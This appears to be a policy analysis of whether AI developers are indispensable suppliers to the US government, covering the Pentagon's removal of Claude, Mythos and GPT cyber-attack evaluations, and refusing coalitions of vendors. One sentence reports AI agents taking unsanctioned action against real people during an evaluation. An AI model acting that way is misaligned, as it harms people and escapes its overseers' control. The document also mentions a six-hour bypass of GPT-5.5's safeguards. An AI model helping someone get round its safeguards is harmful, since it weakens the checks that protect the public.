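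They may also understate how long a buyer starting from scratch would need. OpenAI, Google and xAI had held Pentagon contracts since July 2025, and at least some of them were seeking access to classified networks before the break.

### How many replacements were there?

Michael had deals with eight developers by May, but a deal does not make a company a qualified vendor. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) reports in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* that those three also had contracts for classified networks by October.

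The best evidence of which models are in use comes from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for sorting and analysing military intelligence. Michael said Maven's users had taken to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A cautious count for Maven in September would therefore be two qualified vendors, OpenAI and xAI, rather than eight.

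On 31 August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal (Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). This gave the Pentagon more choice for unclassified work but did not change Anthropic's residual supply index (RSI) on the classified networks.

Having several vendors protects the Pentagon if one of them refuses, but its multi-vendor policy also tries to prevent refusals. On 9 January Hegseth had instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause may leave vendors more room to set limits than it appears to. 吳 notes that OpenAI says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance and the independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control.

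### When did Maven move?

On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, including all the Maven work, which had moved "months ago". According to 吳, several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran.

The two accounts could both be true. By Michael's own figure, a tenth of the work still ran on Claude in September, and some of that could have supported operations against Iran. 吳 writes of the military's main intelligence and data systems but does not name Maven. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), who also relays the BBC in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, names Maven as a system that had used Claude but does not say when it stopped.

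The date of the switch matters because Maven is the best-known classified task that Claude did. If Michael is right, "months ago" means early July at the latest, a little over four months after the break. If the BBC's sources meant Maven, replacing Claude there took about seven months. A buyer able to wait six months could have managed without Claude on Maven in the first case but not in the second. Michael spoke on the record and knew the programme, but he also had good reason to present the switch as quick and easy. According to both accounts, Claude was still doing some classified work more than six months after the break.

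### Exemptions, performance and cost

The March memo nearly made the pivotal test official policy. Units could apply to keep Claude beyond the deadline for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists", and only Davies could approve an exemption. For any task that really met this condition, Anthropic was pivotal even with six months to switch. An approved exemption would therefore be the best evidence that Anthropic was indispensable.

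There seems to be no public record of a waiver allowing use of Anthropic's products beyond the Pentagon's six-month ramp-down. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests" because contractors would find it difficult to certify that no trace of Anthropic's products remained anywhere in their supply chains (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). A contractor could need a waiver because it did not know which of its software suppliers used Claude, even if ChatGPT could do the same job. So a large number of requests would have shown little about whether the military could manage without Claude.

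Evidence on performance is anecdotal. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. This compares recent models with whichever Claude model was already on Maven. Anthropic, which was about to be removed from the system, had little prospect of replacing that model with a newer one. Michael's account suggests that the replacements were good enough for Maven's users, but it does not show how they compared with the best Claude model of the time.

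One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the limits of GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect a model to an inbox. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence about the relative quality of the models, and no evidence about the classified networks.

The cost of the switch is just as hard to establish. According to 吳, a former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not "plug and play" and that removing one after integration would be painful. Trade associations for government contractors told the San Francisco court that their members were having to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. Neither the official nor the associations gave a figure, so it is impossible to know how much the Pentagon would have paid to avoid the switch, which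 is the measure of Anthropic's leverage an economist would want.

### One day, six months and one year

The test should be applied to Claude's main task, which was sifting and summarising intelligence reports on classified networks. Human analysts could do some of this work, but more slowly. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that AI was doing work that used to take days, in a campaign where the next strike might follow in under four hours. Analysts could not have replaced the model at that pace, so it is reasonable to count all of Claude's work as demand.

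If the test allows one day to replace Anthropic, no other qualified vendors were available. If open-weight models were not ready to do the work either, the result depends on whether the installed copies of Claude count as committed supply.

In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon or its contractors had deployed it, and that it could not see what users typed. The government produced no evidence to the contrary and instead raised the concern that a future model might arrive with hidden flaws.

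The installed copies were therefore committed supply, at least technically. They were already handling the military's workload, so Anthropic's RSI for that work was at least 1, even with only a single day allowed. If the copies themselves had disappeared, the RSI would have been 0.

| Time allowed from 27 February | RSI if Anthropic stops supplying but installed copies keep running | RSI if the copies are removed too |
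|---|---|---|
| One day | At least 1 | 0 |
| Six months | At least 1 | About 0.9 |
| One year | Above 1 | Above 1 |

These are rough estimates from public statements, and the 0.9 is the roughest. It treats Michael's 90% as a share of the workload, although the figure could as easily refer to systems or contracts. The figure also dates from two weeks after the six months ended. Most importantly, an average across tasks obscures that the RSI may have been 0 for the tasks that had not moved, which spare capacity on Maven could not serve.

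The one-year result assumes that the replacements were good enough. The year ends on 27 February 2027, but the Pentagon stopped using Claude well before then and had more than one other vendor. The result could still change if military demand grows faster than the rivals' secure computing capacity.

The middle column depends on the law as well as the technology. If Anthropic had withdrawn permission to use Claude, Palantir might have removed it to avoid breaching its own agreement. The Pentagon could have responded by invoking the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had already threatened to use. These possibilities went untested because Anthropic never tried to withdraw permission for the work it had accepted.

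An installed model also loses value with age. Michael said the industry's leader changes every month, maybe every week. Anthropic could have refused to supply better models, which would have hurt the Pentagon more as the months passed, but its rivals were getting ready during the same months. On these estimates, Anthropic could not at any point have denied the Pentagon the work that Claude was already doing.

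### A refusal or an expulsion?

The Pentagon removed Anthropic, whereas a pivotal-supplier test models a seller that withdraws. Anthropic had refused two uses of Claude but was willing to keep supplying it for the rest of the Pentagon's work, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it preferred one. Because the Pentagon chose to give up the installed copies, the right-hand column of the table applies rather than the middle one.

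The government also chose the timing of the phase-out and kept using Claude while replacements were tested. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful. Neither the extra months of service nor the threat would have mattered much if another vendor had been ready.

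Some officials still hoped to avoid the break. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. The dependence on Claude may have been one reason he kept trying, although he did not mention it in the email. It did not win Anthropic the terms it wanted. The government chose seven months of disruption over accepting the two restrictions, although one part of it, the National Security Agency, reportedly kept working with the company by using its Mythos model.

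The seven months it took to replace Claude in work that Anthropic was willing to do are almost no evidence about the two uses it refused. Each of those uses would need its own RSI, and the Pentagon's demand for them isn't public. If Amodei was right that no current model could do either reliably, Anthropic had no useful capability to withhold by refusing them.

Anthropic's restrictions were also weaker than the argument about them implied. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a forbidden use, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply. Claude's training might have led it to refuse some requests. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the Pentagon used a version built for national security work, and outsiders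 cannot tell whether that version would have refused to help with mass surveillance of Americans.

Civilian agencies came closest to an abrupt cut-off. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable Claude and told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A contractor serving the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model.

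These agencies evidently thought they could cope, but the court record does not show how much work they lost. Their experience may also be a poor guide to the military's, because an office that loses its drafting assistant can use slower methods for a few weeks, whereas an intelligence unit in a war may have only hours. Nobody has seen what happens when a model is suddenly removed from a classified network at such a moment. The Pentagon or the companies that ran the servers could have removed Claude, but Anthropic could not have done so by itself. The Pentagon kept Claude running through months of operations against Iran while calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

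## Has any developer been indispensable for government cyber work?

For about three weeks in spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the only model known to have completed a long simulated attack on a company network. A government agency that needed that ability immediately had one possible supplier, but would have had two if it could wait a month.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave only about 40 organisations access, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a general release. Most of these organisations used the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

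### Who in the government had it?

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and electronic spying agency, is part of the Defense Department, which had blacklisted Anthropic. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview anyway. It cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said other parts of the department were also using the model. It was unclear how the NSA was using it. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

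Unnamed officials also described strong demand elsewhere. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, one said all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic and every department except Defense wanted to. A defence official had said during the dispute that talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good". If these accounts are right, they are better evidence of Mythos's value than any test score, because officials were seeking a product from a company that the government was calling a security risk in court. But another official said the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model to see where the frontier was, so some agencies may have wanted Mythos only for evaluation, which wouldn't make them dependent on it.

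The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks, did not have Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also attributed this to unnamed sources, and added that Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. CISA did its existing work without Mythos, so that work did not depend on Anthropic, but the agency lacked a chance to find more flaws sooner. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June agencies still wanted Mythos and were waiting for the White House to tell them how they could use it.

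### How long was Mythos alone?

The best public evidence of what the models can do comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 runs. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, is also made by Anthropic, so it would not have helped an agency that had lost Anthropic as a supplier.

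Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. On 30 April, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulation in 2 of 10 runs (Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*).

Mythos then moved ahead again. A newer version finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Neither the first version of Mythos nor GPT-5.5 had finished it. The results came out on 13 May, based on Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

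| Standard | Mythos | First sign of a rival | Time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish The Last Ones at least once | Announced 7 April | GPT-5.5 result, 30 April | 23 days |
| Finish Cooling Tower at least once | Result published 13 May | OpenAI model solves a harder, different test, 10–13 November | Unknown, perhaps up to six months |

The 23 days measure Mythos's public lead. The actual lead could be shorter, because GPT-5.5 could finish the simulation before the institute published the result, or longer, because Anthropic had Mythos before announcing it.

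The second lead is much harder to date, because there seems to be no public record of when a rival first finished Cooling Tower. The six-month estimate depends on the assumption that a model able to break into a better-defended company network could also have finished Cooling Tower. This is plausible because the first version of Mythos got stuck on the simulation's ordinary IT systems, not on its industrial controls. A rival may have caught up much sooner. The institute also suspended its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people during an evaluation, an incident it reported in August. It was ready to resume most testing only around 1 October (AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

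Ten runs are too few to rank models that are close together. On The Last Ones, the newer Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5, in the same report, in 3. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in twenty runs, a given one would have six or more about 18% of the time by luck. In the institute's tests of separate hacking skills, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than the first Mythos on the hardest tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%, but the difference is within the margin of error (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*).

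When an agency can retry a task, a lower success rate mostly raises its computing bill. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. The first Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, so it needed up to 333 million tokens on average per completed attack. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 and needed up to 500 million. GPT-5.5 would therefore count as a qualified alternative with about two-thirds of the first Mythos's capacity for the same number of tokens. Neither model was reliable for an operation that allows only one attempt.

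### Why equal scores don't make models interchangeable

GPT-5.5 cannot replace Mythos on a network where GPT-5.5 is not authorised, however well it scores. Access can also differ between agencies, as it did between the NSA and CISA in April.

The agency would also have to redo any customisation. If the vendor's engineers work inside the agency, they know things about its networks that a rival's engineers would have to learn. A vendor with a slightly worse model and a good team on site may be harder to replace than one with the top-scoring model.

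The Last Ones and Cooling Tower simulations also had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Two models with equal scores could therefore differ a lot in how well they avoid detection, which matters in spying but hardly at all when an agency scans its own network.

Because of vendors' safeguards, a customer may need the vendor's consent to use even a publicly sold model for cyber work. GPT-5.5 was on general sale when Mythos was not, but the public version had strict limits on hacking. OpenAI offered versions with fewer limits to vetted defenders and was helping federal agencies sign up for them.

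That consent may be hard to enforce through safeguards alone. The Decoder reports that the UK institute took only six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. An agency with many professional hackers could probably find its own workaround, but it would be foolish to depend on one because the vendor could fix the flaw or close the account.

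### The June restrictions

Parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, in June, although Anthropic had not refused to supply them. The Trump administration, citing national security, had imposed export controls on Anthropic that forced it to pull back its most advanced models. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two anonymous people. One said that some analysts had learned they would lose the model, and the other said that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

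The NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had reportedly lost Mythos too. Their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. An unnamed US official told this to The Economist's defence editor, who posted it on X.

The same official disputed a claim by Senator Mark Warner, who had said that the NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to the official, Warner had misunderstood Rudd's description of a red-team exercise. Even if the official is right, the NSA was using Mythos for real security work and not just evaluating it. But neither account shows that the NSA had no other way to do that work.

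The residual supply index (RSI) is the same whether a vendor refuses to supply, suffers an outage or has to obey a government order, but the cause greatly affects the vendor's bargaining power. A vendor that refuses can offer to resume in return for better terms. In June the White House controlled when Mythos 5 could return, so the interruption gave Anthropic little to bargain with.

A tougher contract would not have helped the NSA either, because contract terms can stop a vendor from withdrawing but don't stop another part of the government from restricting the model. A second vendor would have protected the agency, since the order applied only to Anthropic. OpenAI had been enrolling agencies for weeks, but it isn't publicly known whether the analysts who lost Mythos 5 had one of OpenAI's less restricted models on their networks.

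Earlier versions of Mythos were a partial fallback, and open-weight models might have been another. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. That lag limits how long an agency with no other vendor would have to wait for an open model that could do a given task. But both models are Chinese, so US purchasing rules could keep an agency from using them.

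The delay is more serious if the task keeps getting harder, as defence does when attackers get better models. In February, the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, where length is the time a human expert would need. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind could handle tasks only about 36% to 55% as long. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, so the gap may have been wider.

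### The December tests

By December, OpenAI had the best published result. Its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardest simulation, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). Zero Energy has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route through it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

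The institute had not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so these results do not show that OpenAI was the only qualified vendor. They do show how quickly an older model can lose its value as a backup. An agency that lost access to newer OpenAI models and fell back on GPT-5.6 Sol would have been relying on a model that could not pass this test.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. An agency that wanted the same performance would probably need OpenAI's permission to use a version without those safeguards, even though GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale to the public.

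### Do unreleased models make one or two firms pivotal?

A developer may be indispensable because of a model it has not released. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

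If the task is to find such weaknesses before an adversary does, the statement suggests that at least two vendors are capable of it. Neither alone would then be pivotal, provided each had enough computing power and would let the government use its model for this work. Google may be a third. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, without naming sources, that Google had told the government of similar but lesser progress. He adds that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

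But the statement does not say whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If each model finds some that the other misses, a government that wants to find them all needs both companies, and each company is pivotal for the weaknesses that only its model finds. Weaknesses that a company has already reported to officials are committed supply because the company cannot take that information back, but finding new ones still requires the model.

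The answer also depends on the abilities of the NSA, which employs many of the government's best code-breakers and has highly classified tools of its own. If the agency could find the same flaws in the time available, the demand that only an AI vendor could meet would be zero; otherwise, it might be large. Only people with access to that classified work can judge.

An unreleased model also does not count as supply for an agency until the agency can run it. The developer becomes pivotal only if the agency can wait until it can use the model and no rival will be ready by then.

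In this case, according to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause their work on breaking encryption, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limiting what commercial users could do (The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). A pause reverses the usual test because the government needs every capable developer to cooperate. If OpenAI carries on, Anthropic's restraint cannot make up for it. Even full cooperation from US companies might not be enough because, according to the joint statement, American labs are not the only ones doing research.

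Outsiders cannot tell which company is ahead in this research, or by how long, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They coordinated their statement with the administration after a week of confusing warnings, including one from Anthropic about a separate, theoretical attack on the new encryption standards (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). VandeHei also reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, some officials know about capabilities and supply restrictions that no published test would reveal.

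Even when test results are published, they come late. The UK institute began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November and published its results on 1 December, 21 days later. Mythos's first public lead lasted 23 days, so outsiders might not learn of a similar lead until it was almost over.

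## How many developers would have to refuse together?

By September 2026, two or three developers would probably have had to refuse together to stop the Pentagon's best-known AI work. In February, Anthropic was the only supplier of frontier AI on the classified networks.

A refusing coalition is a set of vendors that all decline the same government task. The smallest refusing coalition is the fewest vendors whose withdrawal together would push the residual supply index (RSI) below 1. A vendor that can do this alone is pivotal, and vendors that can do it only together are jointly pivotal. Regulators who use the three-supplier test check whether losing three suppliers would cause a shortage, whereas the aim here is to find how many vendors would have to withdraw to cause one.

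Perekhodtsev and colleagues proposed the same number as a measure of concentration in electricity markets. In their model, once demand exceeds about a third of total capacity, the chance of a high price depends more on how many firms it takes to cause a shortage than on how many firms there are.

### Counting the coalition

For a group of electricity suppliers, CAISO subtracts the whole group's supply before dividing by demand. The version for AI vendors adds back whatever the group cannot withdraw, and like the single-vendor formula it is a construction without a track record:

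RSI of a group = (capacity of the other qualified vendors + the group's committed supply + fallback supply) ÷ the task's demand

To find the smallest refusing coalition, an analyst would:

1. Check that all the qualified vendors and the fallback supply can together meet demand.
2. Rank the vendors by the capacity each could withdraw, leaving out committed supply.
3. Remove the largest, then the next largest, and so on until the remaining supply is less than demand.

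The number of vendors removed is the number that would have to refuse together, because no other group of the same size could withdraw more supply. This shortcut fails if rivals can take over a departing vendor's chips. The analyst then has to test each group separately.

In the example of the agency with documents to analyse, two vendors qualify after six months. Vendor A can process 40 batches a day and Vendor B can process 30.

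| Demand (batches a day) | RSI without A | RSI without B | Smallest refusing coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | A and B together |
| 35 | 0.86 | 1.14 | A alone |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Either one alone |

The same two vendors have far more leverage when the agency needs 50 batches than when it needs 10. An agency that uses five times as much AI without adding vendors makes it easier for a vendor to withhold work it needs. If the agency needs more than 70 batches, it can't get them all even if no vendor refuses.

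With equal vendors, the count takes one line. If *n* vendors each have capacity *c*, and fallback supply is less than demand, the smallest coalition is the first whole number above:

*n* − (demand − fallback supply) ÷ *c*

Four vendors with 50 units each and demand of 100 give 4 − 2 = 2, so it takes three to cause a shortage.

Fallback supply can abruptly change how many developers would have to refuse together. Suppose demand is 10 batches a day and the agency accepts the lower standard, at which C (25 batches) and the open-weight model (8 batches) also qualify. If A, B and C all refuse, the agency can process only 8 batches, so a coalition of three is enough to leave some work undone. If the agency buys chips to run the open-weight model on two more batches a day, no coalition can leave work undone. Those chips are worth more to the agency than a fourth vendor, which would only raise the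 number of refusals needed from three to four.

A coalition is easier for a government to break than for its organizers to build. When demand is 10, the coalition works only if A and B both refuse, so the agency has to win over only one of them.

### Do the developers have chips to spare?

How much computing capacity the vendors have determines whether a real task looks more like the row with demand of 10 or the one with 50. The table shows the research group Epoch AI's estimates of five US developers' capacity in December 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The unit is one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

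| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (xAI, now part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The Pentagon is a large customer by headcount. About 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel have used its GenAI.mil portal, and about 500,000 use AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). At the start of the second Trump administration, only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week in September, perhaps because officials counted users differently.

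These numbers allow a rough estimate of demand. OpenAI serves about a billion users and in 2025 spent about half its computing on running its products. That half comes to 870,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer than one per thousand users. At that rate, two million Pentagon users would need about 1,700, which is 0.1% of OpenAI's capacity and 0.3% of SpaceXAI's. The estimate combines capacity from 2025 with user numbers from 2026. It may also be too low because an office worker with a team of AI agents uses far more computing than someone who asks ChatGPT a simple question, and Pentagon staff had built 100,000 agents by April. But it would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds (about 350 for SpaceXAI) to change the conclusion that any one of these developers owns or rents enough chips to do all of the Pentagon's office work.

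A developer that owns or rents enough chips may not have them free or on the right network. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the conference that Harper covered, "We don't have the capacity. It's not just us; it's industry writ large." Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A developer whose chips are all busy can take on a rival's government work only by turning other customers away. It might do that for a big enough contract, or because of a priority order under the Defense Production Act.

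Secure networks are the more likely bottleneck. The department plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes, and an analyst has to work out separately for each network how many developers would have to refuse together. Capacity on the classified networks is not public, but if it is scarce, a single vendor could be pivotal even if several are authorised.

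With no time to bring in another vendor, the number of authorised models sets a ceiling on the count:

| Task | Frontier developers known to be available | Developers that would have to refuse, if each could do all the work |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil, December 2025 to late August 2026 | Google | 1 |
| GenAI.mil, from 31 August 2026 | Google, OpenAI, xAI | 3 |
| Maven, September 2026 | OpenAI, xAI | 2 |

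The first row has received little attention. Throughout the public dispute over Anthropic's place on the classified networks, the unclassified portal also depended on one developer, Google. Vincent reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined almost nine months after Gemini. The dependence did little harm because Google did not threaten to leave and office work can be delayed longer than wartime operations.

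Even if every developer refused together, they might not be able to stop work that their models already do. Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude on the classified networks. If the same is true of the models that replaced it, their developers could jointly refuse to provide new versions or take on new tasks, but could not stop the existing work.

### Could open-weight models make refusal pointless?

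Fallback supply defeats every coalition only if it meets the task's standard, and open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. The length of the lag depends on the test:

| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
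| Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 (UK AISI) | 4–7 months |

The first figure is from Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, and the next two from its *Open-weight models*. UK AISI, the institute that tested Mythos, found that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months earlier. These results contradict Grogan's claim that open models have reached the frontier, but a lag of four to seven months is short by the standards of government purchasing.

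When a task's difficulty stays fixed, the lag between closed and open models determines how long any coalition's power lasts. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. An agency that needed exactly that level of skill depended on closed vendors in February but could have used GLM-5.2, an open model, from June if it had the chips and was free to use a Chinese model. A coalition keeps its power over an agency that always needs the best model available.

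US rules on foreign AI make the lag much longer. The table below uses scores from Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests.

| Model | Country | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | US | Closed | 158.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | China | Open | 151.6 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | US | Closed | 141.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | US | Open | 140.8 |

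Kimi K2.6 was less than 7 points behind GPT-5.5. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, was more than 17 points behind, at about the level of a closed model from 15 months before GPT-5.5. An agency that had to rely on gpt-oss-120b in spring 2026 would have lost more than a year of progress. That loss may be acceptable for summarising routine documents, but probably not for finding software flaws before an enemy does.

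The Pentagon seems to want a better American fallback. Its 1 May agreements for classified networks included Nvidia and a start-up called Reflection. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes Reflection as a maker of open-source models, and TechSpot took the inclusion of the two companies as a sign of a push toward such models. But an agreement does not show that an open-weight model is running on a classified network, let alone that it meets the standard for a given task. There seems to be no public list of the open-weight models authorised for those networks. Until there is, an outsider should assume that this fallback supplies no capacity for demanding classified work, but treat it as a possible reason a coalition might fail.

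If Reflection runs its model as a service instead of handing over the weights, it is one more vendor that could refuse.

A government would also need chips to run an open model. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a determined government could probably find enough. But a few cloud companies own much of the rest, and they can also refuse.

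### Hosts and integrators

At least two other companies usually stand between a developer and a government user. The host runs the data centre, the integrator builds the software that connects the model to the agency's data, and either can stop the work.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch AI calculated from chip purchase data that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* adds that a developer may lack operational control of the chips a cloud partner uses to sell its model, and so be unable to move them to research. Such a developer may also need the cloud partner's help to expand its government service when a rival withdraws.

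The Pentagon's eight agreements therefore gave it fewer than eight alternatives. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. TechSpot points out that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computing environments in which the models run. If OpenAI's model ran only on Microsoft's secure cloud, for example, the Pentagon would need both companies to use it, and would lose access if either refused.

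To count how many companies would have to refuse together, including hosts and integrators, an analyst would list the companies on each route from a model to the user. Suppose three developers, D1, D2 and D3, can each do all of a task. D1 and D2 run on cloud X, D3 runs on cloud Y, and users reach all three through integrator P.

| Who refuses | Smallest coalition |
|---|---|
| Developers only | 3 (D1, D2 and D3) |
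| Hosts only | 2 (X and Y) |
| Integrators only | 1 (P) |

P is pivotal even though it has trained no model, and a fourth developer would not help the agency if its model also went through P. If the agency builds a direct connection to D3, P is no longer pivotal, and the smallest coalition is two companies, such as P and D3, or X and Y. Removing the largest vendor first no longer works, because one company may be on several routes. The analyst has to try every company, then every pair, then every group of three.

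Palantir is the obvious candidate for P. Every US combatant command uses its Maven system, which has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Pentagon is extending Maven from intelligence to logistics, supply chains and budgets. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). More than 100,000 people use it, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper.

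The switch from Claude is good evidence of the difference between the two dependencies. As Vincent reported, the Pentagon replaced the developer inside Maven but kept Palantir. To replace Palantir, it would have to rebuild the system that surrounds the models, including the tools for managing targets and planning operations that CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes. If the Pentagon has shut down the older systems that Maven replaced, it can't easily go back to them.

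Critics of Palantir's role were warning about long-term dependence on one contractor in March (*Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026)). Officials have said much less about this dependence than about Anthropic, presumably because Palantir has shown no sign of refusing anything. Likelihood of refusal is a reasonable way to rank today's risks, but the pivotal test measures what would happen if a company withdrew, however unlikely that is. By that standard, the multi-vendor policy has not reduced the Pentagon's larger dependence, which is on Palantir. If Palantir withdrew, some of the work could still go on outside Maven, since analysts can put documents into a model by hand, and the installed software might keep running for a time without Palantir's help.

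A company can also be both a developer and a host. SpaceX competes with Google through Grok and, according to Epoch AI, rents computing capacity to Google. If Google used any of that capacity for government work, a refusal by SpaceX would remove SpaceX as a vendor and also reduce the capacity Google had for that work.

### The chance that one refusal is decisive

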